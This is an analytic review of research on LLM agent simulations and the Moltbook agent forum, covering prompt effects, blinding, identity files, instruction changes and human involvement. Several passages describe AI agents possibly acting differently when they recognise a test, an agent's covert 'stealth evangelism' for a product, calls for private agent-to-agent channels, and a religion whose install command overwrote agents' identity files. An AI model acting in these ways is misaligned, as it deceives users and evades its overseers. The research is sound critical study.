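Agents given the steering passage repeated its instruction in their reasoning and endorsed the story, while agents without it often asked for independent verification. The gap in belief was 23 percentage points, and it was still 16 points when the researchers reworded the prompts, so the original phrasing alone doesn't explain it. The steering version could still be useful for studying how a rumour spreads among biased people, but it can't show that the bias emerges from the agents' interaction.

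The neutral version still contains the line about simulating a real person, however, and the model still has the habits it learned in training. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 558 agents in every version of their simulation of the Chinese platform Weibo. The agents read that users mostly like posts in one version, that users mostly repost in another, and nothing about what users normally do in a third. Peng and colleagues treat the third version as a condition to measure, because a default prompt is not an empty control. Likewise, deleting the confirmation bias passage shows what GPT-3.5 does with the remaining text, which may differ from what people do. The deletion also shortens the prompt, a difference that placebo text could remove.

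### The blinding problem

Researchers normally don't tell volunteers what varies between groups or why, a practice called blinding. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, show that blinding causes a problem with language models. If the prompt doesn't explain why something has changed, the model also changes its guesses about what the prompt leaves out.

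Researchers asked GPT-4o mini whether a customer would buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. Each prompt gave one price and didn't mention an experiment. About 1,000 Americans answered similar questions. Their demand fell as the price rose, but the simulated customers' demand first rose and then fell, even when the researchers excluded the price of zero.

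To see what the model was assuming, Gui and Toubia had it fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the price in the prompt was higher, the model assumed that the customer had paid more last time and that competing products cost more. Prices tend to move together in a real shop, so these assumptions are sensible there, but they are wrong in an experiment because choosing a new price for a volunteer doesn't change what that volunteer paid last month.

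In the notation of causal inference, the researchers wanted P(buy | do(price)), the chance of a purchase when somebody sets the price from outside. But P(buy | price), the chance of a purchase in the kind of shop where that price occurs, is also a reasonable interpretation of the prompt. Because the wording fits both, even a perfect model couldn't determine which one the researchers meant.

Adding the missing details to the prompt can introduce new errors. When Gui and Toubia fixed the competitor's price in the prompt for Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coke if it cost no more than the competing product and refused it otherwise. Mentioning the competitor had made its price the deciding factor, though real shoppers are less attentive to it. As Gui and Toubia expanded each customer's profile from 14 personal characteristics to 30, the predictions first improved and then got worse.

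Gui and Toubia therefore recommend revealing the design. In their revised prompt, they ask the model to act as an expert predicting customer behaviour, and tell it that the price is random and that the customer doesn't know this. Errors fell for every GPT model they tested, by between 1 and over 60 per cent. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still very large. The revision also changed the model's role from customer to expert, so the disclosure may not account for all of the improvement.

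In Harrow End, the same difficulty arises if a researcher tests whether expensive bread makes villagers less generous. A loaf costs two coins in one version and six in the other. If the prompt gives no reason for the price, the model may infer that the harvest failed and families are hungry, and either assumption could change how much people share. If the prompt adds that the harvest was normal and a rival baker charges two coins, the villagers may become preoccupied with the rival. If it explains that researchers chose the price at random, it reveals to Piet that he is in an experiment about prices, and he can guess what they expect. Story framings and statements about AI identity also carry unstated assumptions.

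This recommendation and the unawareness principle suit different tasks, although they appear to conflict. An expert who predicts customers' behaviour from outside can know the design without spoiling anything, but a villager can't, because the researcher wants to observe what the villager does. Researchers can partly solve this by putting the random choice into the story, for instance by having the village council draw the price of bread by lot every Monday. The villagers then have a reason for the price that is unrelated to the harvest, and they don't need to hear about a study. The lottery is new lore, so both versions of the village would need it.

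### Does recognition change behaviour?

Zhou and colleagues interpret their recognition rate as a sign that agents, like people under observation, adjust their behaviour to the experiment. They cite a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, whose title states that language models often know when they are being evaluated. That makes it plausible that some agents can also tell a simulated society from a real one, but it doesn't show that they act on the knowledge.

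The audit can't show this either, because it measured recognition and behaviour in different models. GPT-5.6 and its contemporaries identified the experiments in 2026, while the reruns used older models such as GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini. Even within one model, being able to answer a question about Heider's theory doesn't mean the theory influences an agent's opinion of its neighbour.

The agents' reasoning is somewhat better evidence that recognising a theory affected their choices. In the original balance experiment, agents often mentioned Heider's theory while deciding how to treat each other, although a model's stated reasons can differ from the causes of its choice. The connection experiment is evidence against such an effect, because a few agents still collected many of the connections after the researchers removed the friend counts that hinted at the theory being tested.

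A simulated village that conforms because its members influence each other may look exactly like one that conforms because the model reproduces textbook findings from its training data. The title of a 2025 paper by Barrie and Törnberg calls emergent behaviour in language models "observationally equivalent to data leakage". To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change what the agents know about the study while keeping their situation the same.

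Orne's panic button experiment suggests one way to test whether agents act on the researchers' hypothesis. Three versions of Harrow End could have the same neighbours, messages and question, but different prompts. One prompt would add that researchers expect villagers to follow the majority, another that they expect villagers to act independently, and the third would not mention expectations. If conformity rises and falls with the stated hypothesis, the agents will act on a hypothesis they are given. That wouldn't prove that they also act on one they have to infer.

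Disguising the experiment would test more directly whether recognition affects the results. Researchers could keep the rules and information but change the setting and wording until fresh copies of the same model can no longer name the study. They would also need comparison versions that are changed just as much but that the model still recognises, because any rewording may alter its other assumptions. If the effect shrinks only in the versions the model fails to recognise, recognition is probably contributing to it.

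Orne also used simulators, people who had not received a treatment but acted as if they had. If they behaved like the treated group, the cues alone could explain the result. This test is less informative for language models. A fresh copy of the model that predicts what the villagers will do performs nearly the same task as an agent playing a villager, so the two may agree even if neither has recognised that the scenario is a study.

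Zhou and colleagues suggest using models trained only on historical text. One of these, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on nothing written after 1930, so it can't have learned about Heider's theory or the conformity experiments of the 1950s. If its agents still followed the majority, memory of those experiments couldn't be the reason. A failure to follow the majority would be harder to explain, because such a model also differs from current ones in size, training and what it has learned about how neighbours behave.

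## Identity files and platform instructions on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. Agents write posts and comments, vote on them, earn karma for popular contributions and create communities called submolts. People can read everything but can only post through an agent. Thousands of operators (the people who set up the agents) each contributed an agent and some of its text, whereas a single team at Altera wrote the cast for its Minecraft towns.

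Moltbook grew quickly and then became less active. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) counted 149 agents on 30 January and over 27,000 by 5 February. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) report in *Form Without Function* that the total had passed 120,000 by 9 March, but that 92.7 per cent of the agents with at least five posts or comments had by then been silent for more than two days. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) found that only 3,479 authors wrote the 202,213 posts from 19 April to 3 May, and that the busiest tenth wrote 78 per cent of them. AI Magazine has reported a deal for Meta to acquire the platform.

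### What an agent reads

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that stays active on the operator's computer. The operator installs Moltbook as a "skill", a file of instructions called skill.md. Following these instructions, the agent schedules itself to download a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carry out the steps in it. The steps include checking the feed and perhaps commenting and posting. To register, the agent sends one request to the site, and the operator confirms the account by email and with a post on X.

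The operator's own text is in a set of files that OpenClaw loads into every prompt. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inspected the complete set-up of one agent, Corvus, and estimated the length of each part.

| Text in Corvus's prompt | Approximate length in tokens |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw's system prompt | 9,600 |
| Descriptions of the tools the agent can use | 8,000 |
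| Seven configuration files, including SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md | 3,430 |
| Record of the agent's dealings with Moltbook | 3,750 |
| Instructions downloaded from Moltbook | 500 |
| Recent session history | 2,000 or more |

Without the session history, this comes to about 25,300 tokens before the agent sees a single post. A typical post adds 200.

SOUL.md describes the agent's character and condition. It includes encouragement such as "Have opinions" and "You're becoming someone", along with the line "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory." IDENTITY.md adds a name, a comparison to some creature and a few autobiographical details. In the terms used for Agnes's prompt, SOUL.md is mostly frame and IDENTITY.md is mostly persona.

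OpenClaw supplies a common template for these files, and operators can edit them. Dube and colleagues quoted the lines from one agent's setup and did not survey others, so nobody knows how many agents read exactly these words.

### From SOUL.md to talk of consciousness

Dube and colleagues collected 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments by 47,379 agents, written between 27 January and 18 February. A program grouped English posts with similar meanings into topics, and 733 topics remained after the researchers set aside spam and filler. Claude Sonnet 4 then classified each topic from its label and ten keywords.

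| What the topic is about | Share of topics | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| The agents themselves | 10.4% | 21.3% |
| Relations between AIs and humans, or human society | 16.7% | 15.8% |
| Anything else, such as software or finance | 73.0% | 62.9% |

Agents wrote about themselves in 46.6 per cent of posts on community matters and 44.2 per cent of posts on philosophy, but in only 5.2 per cent of posts on economics.

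Dube and colleagues matched what agents wrote to what their prompts contained. They coded 300 posts by hand and found 103 about the agent's own work, which they trace to the files on its tools and tasks. They trace posts about memory and existence to SOUL.md. This file presents the gap between sessions as something that happens to the agent. The model has learned from human writing how people reason about forgetting, dependence and death, and it applies that reasoning to the agent when it continues the text. One agent wrote that its memory "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember", which is a fair description of how OpenClaw works. The premise about session gaps returns in every prompt, and the researchers call its steady pull "existential gravity".

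This plausibly explains individual posts, but it is a much weaker explanation of how common such posts are, because the researchers never ran agents without SOUL.md. They predict that shortening the file, or changing its content from session to session, would reduce talk about the self, but did not test this. Cloos and colleagues did remove a SOUL.md file, but from agents living alone on islands, and they changed the system prompt at the same time. A model might also write about machine consciousness without any such file, as the science-fiction hypothesis predicts.

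Some of the supporting arguments are weak. Dube and colleagues say that SOUL.md benefits from coming early in the prompt, where models pay more attention than in the middle. But in the order they give, the system prompt and tool descriptions come first, so SOUL.md starts about 17,600 tokens in. They also stress that fixed text fills over 99 per cent of the prompt. But SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md together have only about 710 tokens, less than 3 per cent of the prompt, so their influence can't come from length.

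SOUL.md also can't explain why agents write about themselves so much more under philosophy than under economics, since the file is in the prompt either way. The simpler explanation is that economic topics such as token prices give agents less reason to write about themselves. When a post draws on Stoicism or Islamic scholarship, which no file mentions, the researchers attribute it to knowledge that the files activate indirectly. If posts can be explained this way, it is hard to think of one that would count against the theory.

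The shares are also uncertain. Three of the researchers read 200 posts and judged what each was about. The automated label agreed with their majority only 35.3 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. I think the table shows that agents wrote about themselves a good deal, but I would not rely on the figure of 21.3 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues used a cruder method on posts from the first nine days and found words such as "consciousness" or "autonomy" in 29.2 per cent of them. The quarter of agents that used this language most interacted with 38 per cent fewer partners than the next quarter. This is some evidence against the idea that agents pick up the language from each other, and it fits better with an explanation based on prompts or models.

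Terms from the identity files made their way into the platform's culture. Agents founded a religion called Crustafarianism, with a lobster god, five tenets and a doctrine that consciousness is a kind of moulting. Its version of an afterlife is the survival of memory through backups of SOUL.md. The lobster presumably comes partly from the names Moltbook and OpenClaw, which most agents on the site had in their prompts.

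### Six changes to the instructions

Moltbook's operators edited their instruction files several times in the first weeks, and every agent that followed the schedule downloaded the new text. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 old versions from the Wayback Machine and found six substantial changes. They compared behaviour in the seven days before each change with behaviour in the seven days after it, or the four days after it for the last change.

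| Date | Change | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts that receive a comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | In its first 24 hours, an agent may write 3 posts and 20 comments | First-day actions per new agent: 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day: 24,055 to 4,167 |
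| 25 February | Agents solve a maths puzzle before a post appears; looser rules on following others | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 |
| About 1 March | New checklist: answer replies to your own posts first, upvote what you enjoy, don't post just because time has passed | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits take effect immediately, while soft guidance has no effect until it becomes a numbered step in the checklist. In their view, the platform instructions drive posting volume, commenting, spam and upvoting.

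The timing is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because all the agents received each change together, leaving no comparison group. Other events also overlapped with the changes. The largest was a craze for minting a cryptocurrency token by posting a fixed line of code. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 148,000 Moltbook agents, reports 356,389 such posts on 9 February alone, 96 per cent of that day's total.

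The token-minting craze may explain much of the apparent effect of the limits on new agents. Their average number of posts on the first day fell only from 3.8 to 3.6, still above the supposed limit of three, while comments fell from about 29 per agent to fewer than one. A cap of 20 comments would produce so low an average only if very few newcomers were commenting anyway, which could easily happen if a wave of new accounts minted tokens and never joined a discussion.

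The cryptocurrency ban also had less effect than the 83 per cent fall in the number of cryptocurrency posts suggests. Their share of posts in the main community only fell from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent, so total posting there must have dropped by about four-fifths in the same week. The share sank to 15.1 per cent by late February, then rebounded to 53.1 per cent after the change of 25 February.

The hard limits are also problematic as evidence about prompts. If Moltbook's server rejects an agent's twenty-first comment, the limit works even on an agent that has never read the rule. The drop then results from what the software allows and is not evidence of how the written rule affects a model.

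The March checklist is the best test of whether wording affects behaviour, because its instruction not to post merely because time has passed can only work if agents read it. Posts per day then fell by 48 per cent, but they had more than doubled the week before and remained above their mid-February level, so some of the fall may just have been the end of a surge.

Other results from March are harder to reconcile with the claim that agents do whatever the checklist contains. The share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent, and the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5 to 60.9 per cent, although the same instruction covered both. Authors took part in 13.1 per cent of their own threads before the change and 12.7 per cent after it, even though answering replies was the new top priority. Four days may have been too short for the instruction to take effect.

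Some habits persisted through all six changes, including an agreeable tone, similar vocabulary in every community and profiles that mostly concern AI or technology. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these habits to the underlying models. They include post authors' absence from their own threads among these habits, although elsewhere they attribute it to the lack of a checklist step.

The uniformity's persistence through the six changes is weak evidence for the models' role, because none of the changes addressed tone or profiles. The changes also didn't affect OpenClaw's system prompt or the agents' identity files, which were outside Moltbook's control. Dube and colleagues would attribute the uniformity to those files, while Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute it to the models. The files and the models both remained in place throughout, so the before-and-after comparisons can't show which one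 caused the uniformity.

### Declared personas and actual posts

If SOUL.md can direct what an agent writes about, an agent's individual persona might do the same. Feng and colleagues tested this with the descriptions on agents' profiles. They converted each description and each of the agent's posts and comments into embeddings, then measured how similar the description was to the posts and comments.

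For comparison, the study shuffled the posts and comments among agents, paired them with those agents' descriptions, and set a similarity threshold that only 5 per cent of these random pairs exceeded. When paired with their own author's description, 5.8 per cent of posts and 11.0 per cent of comments exceeded the threshold. Agents' comments therefore had some connection with their own descriptions, but their posts matched their own descriptions hardly better than they matched another agent's.

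Zerhoudi and colleagues found much the same with communities, since 97.9 per cent of agents never posted in one that suited their profile. This partly reflects another default, as every example post in Moltbook's instructions used the main community, "general", which received 63.4 per cent of all posts. An agent that copied the examples would be counted as posting outside its profile whatever its interests were. However, token minting inflates the share of posts in "general", and the examples never changed, so their effect can't be measured by comparing posts before and after a change.

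The match also weakened over time. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Feng and colleagues suggest that outside influences pull agents away from their interests. They also compared posts before and after each agent's most upvoted post and found a larger fall, from 0.345 to 0.256. They interpret this as drift caused by social reward.

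Introductions could account for part of both results. A new agent's first post is often about who it is, so it resembles the profile more than later posts do. Comparing posts before and after a randomly chosen post would show how much of the fall happens without any reward. Token minting is another possible cause, because minting posts contain a line of code that doesn't resemble any agent's profile. These posts made up 57.2 per cent of the whole dataset, and the paper doesn't mention removing them from these comparisons.

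More importantly, Feng and colleagues measured agents' public profile descriptions, which are often short taglines, and had no access to their SOUL.md files. When Roytburg and Ippolito put Moltbook personas directly into system prompts, they could identify an agent's persona from the agent's wording far more often than by chance. The weak match on the live platform may therefore mean only that the tagline leaves out most of what the agent reads.

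### Claims on behalf of all agents

Cha and Kim looked for a more specific kind of identity talk, in which an agent speaks for AI agents as a group. To count as a strong identity claim, a post had to identify with AI agents and do at least two of the following:

- claim that agents share a situation or fate
- set them apart from others, such as humans or AI companies
- state what agents are owed, threatened by or obliged to do

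The researchers used a language model to label 1,706 posts, most of them about outside events such as court rulings, security breaches and new benchmark results. Strong claims appeared in 6.5 per cent of the posts about events and 3.0 per cent of ordinary posts. They were most common in posts on law and regulation, at 11.9 per cent.

Only 26 of the 227 accounts in the analysis made any strong claim. Two of them made 44 per cent of these claims, and a single account wrote 46 per cent of the claims about law. Cha and Kim compare these accounts to "frame entrepreneurs", the sociological term for activists who persuade a movement to see events in a certain way. They acknowledge that a few busy accounts with unusual prompts or training would produce exactly the same pattern. I find that explanation simpler, because it doesn't assume the accounts have a strategy.

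The number of claims is uncertain because a second model confirmed only 19 of 50 that the first had identified. Their concentration matters more here, because one operator's configuration may have produced nearly half of the examples. Anyone reading the posts in bulk without knowing this could easily conclude that agents generally respond to court rulings by asserting their rights.

This doesn't contradict Dube and colleagues' account of SOUL.md. The lines they quote concern one agent's memory and character, not agents as a class. Such a file might lead thousands of agents to wonder about their own continuity without leading any to demand rights for other agents. The two studies also cover different months, and far fewer accounts were posting by the end of April.

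### Why a default can outweigh a persona

Suppose 1,000 agents write ten posts each, and the line about waking up fresh raises the share of posts about memory from one in twenty to one in five. The line then adds 1,500 posts about memory, enough to change the character of the whole platform. But it explains none of the differences between agents, because they all read it. The same is true of the sentence about a platform for AI agents in Roytburg and Ippolito's prompts.

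Individual personas have the opposite problem. A chess coach and a poet each write a few more posts on their own subject, so they add little to any one theme. The personas on Moltbook were also too alike to have much of this effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 62 per cent of profiles mentioned something related to AI or technology. When most agents describe themselves this way, a post about AI fits a stranger's profile as well as the author's own, and Feng and colleagues' shuffled comparison will find no match even if every agent stays in character.

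The example shows that a powerful default and weak personas are compatible. It doesn't show that SOUL.md has an effect of that size.

### What observation leaves open

Measuring the file's effect from posts alone would be difficult even with a copy of every agent's configuration, because operators choose what goes in the file. An operator who enjoys conversations about machine consciousness may write a more soulful file, choose a model that likes the subject and encourage the agent to discuss it. The file would then predict the posts well, but some of that correlation would come from the operator's taste rather than the file's effect. Operators can also dictate posts. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people were often involved.

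Some accounts probably don't follow the files at all. The busiest of the persistent accounts that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined performed 58,995 actions, typically 0.012 seconds apart. A language model can't process a feed and write a reply that fast, so a simple script probably did the posting. The number of independent operators is also unclear. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost every linked X account controlled exactly one agent and concluded that there were no bot farms. But Zhang and colleagues, who looked at names, timing and duplicate text, found signs of coordination in 13.7 per cent of agents, including one message posted 2,411 times under 136 names.

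Most agents' models are also unknown. Only 1.5 per cent of profiles name a model, and 89 per cent of those name Claude. Operators choose both the model and the files, so a difference between two agents could come from either.

Occasionally an operator changes an agent's model and keeps its identity files. On 29 January, an agent announced that it had been Claude Opus 4.5 an hour earlier and was now Kimi K2.5, a model from a different company. It compared the change to waking in another body, quoted Seneca and described itself as a pattern that forms again whenever the conditions are right. If its files stayed the same, the new model's immediate return to the old theme is what Dube and colleagues would expect. But the switch was also an obvious subject for a post, and there is no record of what either model would have posted that day without it.

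## Undisclosed human prompting behind viral posts

Operators can influence a Moltbook post by writing the agent's files or, far more directly, by typing the post themselves. The post appears under the agent's name whether a person typed it or a model composed it unattended. In the platform's first week, screenshots spread of posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a lobster religion and announced the end of humanity, but readers had no way to tell who had written the posts.

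### Five degrees of involvement

Suppose Agnes, the village baker, has a Moltbook account, and a post under her name announces a Church of the Loaf. Her operator could have contributed to the post in five ways.

| What the operator does | Example | Who writes the post |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the identity file | "You have always longed for a sign from heaven." | The model |
| Suggests a topic | "Post something about religion today." | The model |
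| Dictates the post | "Post this: the Church of the Loaf is open." | The operator |
| Posts through the account | Sends the text to the site without running the model | The operator |
| Selects what to publicise | Shares the one strange post out of 200 | The model |

The first degree applies to nearly every agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that the operator's files set an agent's beliefs, voice and topics, and compares the result to a "programmable persona". Religious longings that an operator gives Agnes in January can still influence what she posts in March, even if nobody has messaged her since.

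The choice of which posts to share can mislead the public even when the model wrote every word. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports nearly 43,000 posts a day by 31 January. At that rate, if one post in 10,000 called for a robot uprising by chance, about four would appear every day, and a screenshot of any one of them would be enough for a headline.

An AI character can produce dramatic posts without dramatic instructions. In *Autoreflection*, the philosopher Holly Lewis describes building a character in 2024 on Butterflies, a social app for AI characters, and designing it to apply existentialism to itself. It posted pictures of a brooding metal figure in a beret. Within hours it was playing a malevolent AI that wanted to destroy cities, a plot Lewis had not requested.

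### The open database

A person could post through an agent's account on Moltbook without using a model, by sending the site an ordinary web request. Moltbook had no way of checking whether the sender was an AI.

For a time, outsiders could also post as other people's agents. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, Moltbook's founder had let AI write all the site's code. Wiz's researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in that code. The database lacked the rules that should have limited what the key could open, so anyone could read and change its contents. These included 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations between agents, and access keys for 1.5 million agents, which an outsider could use to post as those agents. Wiz confirmed that it could change live posts by rewriting one.

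The researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the flaw independently, and 404 Media reported it. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* says that 404 Media confirmed the exposure itself. Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last hole at about 01:00 UTC the next morning.

The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. This average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had, because anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple program. *MoltGraph* (2026) found 2,328 agents linked to the founder's X account, which it attributes to maintenance and testing. The next largest number linked to one account was four.

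None of these reports shows that anyone used the flaw to write a viral post. But several of the famous themes first appeared between 28 and 30 January, before the repair, so the name on a post from those days doesn't prove who wrote it. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had made a post.

### Judging agents by their timing

Li tried to separate prompted agents from scheduled ones by the timing of their posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, and Moltbook's early instructions set at least four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while a person would prompt it at irregular times.

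The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. If its intervals are 1, 1, 1 and 21 hours, the mean is 6, the standard deviation is about 8.7, and the score is about 1.4. Li calculated this for the 9,838 agents that posted at least five times in Moltbook's first two weeks. The other 82 per cent of agents posted too little to classify.

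| Coefficient of variation | Agents | Share | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

The threshold for autonomy is very strict. An agent that visits every four hours and is never prompted by anyone can miss it if it posts only when it finds something in the feed to respond to. If it posts with the same probability p at each visit, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p), so it has to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to score below 0.5. If it posts on one visit in five, it scores 0.89 and counts as unclear.

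Long interruptions push the score higher. Moltbook went offline in early February, for 44 hours according to Li. An agent that posted every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it, would score about 1.5 and count as human-influenced. Li doesn't mention removing this gap when describing the method. The switch to 30-minute check-ins on 5 February, midway through the study, would also have changed the rhythm of an agent that followed its instructions.

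Other researchers' results confirm that irregular timing is poor evidence of a human. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents posted irregularly, although they were clearly automated. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, used a different test of regularity that gives little weight to a few long gaps. It classed 79 per cent of 38,199 longer-lived agents with at least ten posts or comments as running on a schedule. Their test is looser and their agents are different, so 79 per cent isn't the true share either, but the gap between 15 and 79 per cent shows how much the estimate depends on how regularity is defined.

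The method can also err in the other direction. An operator can write "recommend my product in every post" into an agent's file just once, and the agent will advertise on a regular schedule. Li acknowledges that operators could also send prompts at regular times. *Autoreflection* argues that regular timing can be conclusive while irregular timing is only evidence, and uses machine-like timing to rule out a human puppeteer behind three agents. This is a good argument that nobody typed each post, but it doesn't rule out a standing instruction.

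### The shutdown as a test

Li used the shutdown to check the classification. Moltbook had reset every agent's access by the time it returned on 3 February, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concludes that the agents with the most human involvement came back first.

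The gap may have produced some of this result. An agent that posted before the shutdown and again soon after it has a long interval in its record, which raises its score even if it normally posts at regular intervals. The reset also affected both scheduled and hand-operated agents, so a quick return shows that an operator was paying attention, but not that the operator dictated anything afterwards.

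The paper's account of the shutdown and restart is also inconsistent. In one passage, Li says that scheduled agents resumed before human operators did, and uses this to explain why the autonomous share rose to 47.9 per cent in the days after the restart. The stated start of the shutdown, 17:35 UTC on 31 January, would make it 68 hours long instead of 44, and Wiz was still editing a live post several hours after that time. A start one day later would fit both the 44 hours and Wiz's timeline, but Li used the earlier date to separate posts made before the breach from those made after it.

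Li looked for supporting evidence in the wording of posts and the X profiles of the agents' owners, but neither was related to timing, so the shutdown remains the main check on the method. Li finished the paper less than three weeks after data collection began, relied heavily on AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

The evidence of spam is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February. When they commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which would be very unlikely if the agents were independent.

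### Six themes and their first posts

To find where the viral themes came from, Li searched for the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords. Li then classified that author's timing and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | First appearance (UTC) | First author's timing | Change in share of content | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | Irregular | 10.2% to 4.0% | Probably human |
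| Cryptocurrency promotion | 29 January, 00:42 | Irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.5 | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | 29 January, 20:40 | Irregular | 0.51% to 0.18% | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | Unclear | 0.43% to 0.06% | Probably human |
| "My human" | Not given | Not classified | 17.2% to 4.4% | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not given | Not classified | 0.75% to 0.48% | Mixed |

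Li stresses that no theme started with a clearly autonomous agent, but chance alone could easily produce this result. Only 15.3 per cent of the classified agents counted as autonomous. If the four classified first authors had been drawn at random from these agents, the chance that none would be autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51 per cent.

The falls after the restart are also hard to interpret. "My human" fell more steeply than consciousness or Crustafarianism, and Li attributes this to an interruption in the platform's own suggestions. Moltbook's instructions to agents had included the suggestion to "share something you helped your human with today." If a theme can shrink for that reason, a fall doesn't identify a human author. The verdict on hostility to humans relies mainly on that theme's fall, because the theme's first author scored 0.88.

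The keywords are also too broad. The consciousness keywords included "awareness" and "existence", and the first match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. The hostility keywords included "humans are", which could equally begin a compliment. The first author to use such words may have had no connection to the posts that later went viral.

### The Church of Molt

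The founding post of Crustafarianism announced that the Church of Molt was open and that 63 prophet seats remained. Another post asked agents to spread the "Clawspel" to other sites, including their humans' social networks, and gave a website address. *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports that the church's installation command replaced an agent's SOUL.md and memory with versions containing its gospel. An agent that ran the command would preach because its identity file instructed it to, much as Norman did in Project Sid.

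One agent accounted for most of the traffic, although some activity continued after it stopped posting. *Mind Viruses* notes that the idea may have spread partly through people who found the website interesting. It concludes that probably no self-spreading idea succeeded on Moltbook, despite several attempts.

The church's founding post refers to "we who answered", but nothing confirms that anybody had answered yet. Zhang and colleagues write that religion emerged "organically" and cite the church's 153 posts and 51 subscribers, but those numbers measure its size, not its origin. Li considers the absurd humour and the precise number of seats typical of a human author, but language models also write absurd announcements when their context suggests it.

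Nobody has published the founding agent's prompt. Its operator may have dictated the whole doctrine, suggested a religion, or found it the next morning.

### Private channels and the end of humanity

Calls for private communication between agents attracted attention early, including from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who was impressed that agents were discussing it. One prominent account, eudaemon_0, had an interest in the subject because it promotes ClaudeConnect, a tool for secure contact between agents (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*). *MoltGraph* counts 3,191 comments on three of eudaemon_0's posts.

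Having a product to promote gives eudaemon_0's operator a motive to tell it what to write, but doesn't show that the operator did so. The agent could have started from a file that mentioned the tool and developed the argument for privacy on its own. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

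The posts about ending humanity were popular but rare. Zhang and colleagues found that the highest-scoring post on the site, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, but they classified only 0.47 per cent of posts as hostile to humans and 9.92 per cent as friendly. The score is a poor measure of agents' opinions because it amounts to more than 40 votes for each human owner Wiz counted, and because the database flaw had made it possible to manipulate votes.

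Some hostile slogans had an obvious commercial or competitive purpose. Li found 118 identical posts reading "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans", whose authors were trading upvotes. Neither the prompt behind "NUCLEAR WAR" nor the operator's part in the post is public.

### What operators say they did

Lai and colleagues asked operators directly. They interviewed 11 and surveyed another 53, after measuring how varied and distinctive their agents' posts were.

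Operators mostly described setting a direction and supplying material. One discussed books with his agent at length and called this giving it "a library card". Another supplied theology, slug biology and a religion he had invented. A third wanted to promote his project and cared little about the content of the posts as long as they gained karma and got past the spam filter. His agent called its strategy "stealth evangelism", which meant raising a problem that the product solves and mentioning the product only if asked, so other agents would have seen a philosophical discussion.

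In the survey, 53 per cent of operators had supplied material of their own and 45 per cent had written a persona. Almost all had changed their agent's setup at some point, and about two-thirds did so at least weekly. In interviews, operators often cited repetition as a reason for these changes. One broadened his agent's subject from food affordability to finance because the agent was "always responding to the same stuff".

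Agents' output became narrower over time. Lai and colleagues measured the average distance in meaning among the posts and comments an agent wrote in a week. Identical texts score 0, and unrelated posts by different Reddit users score about 0.89. Agents observed for eight weeks averaged 0.49, while comparable Reddit users averaged 0.79. Over an agent's first four weeks, the distance fell by about 0.013 a week. It fell for 65 per cent of agents with at least four weeks of data, though the trend was statistically significant for only 13 per cent.

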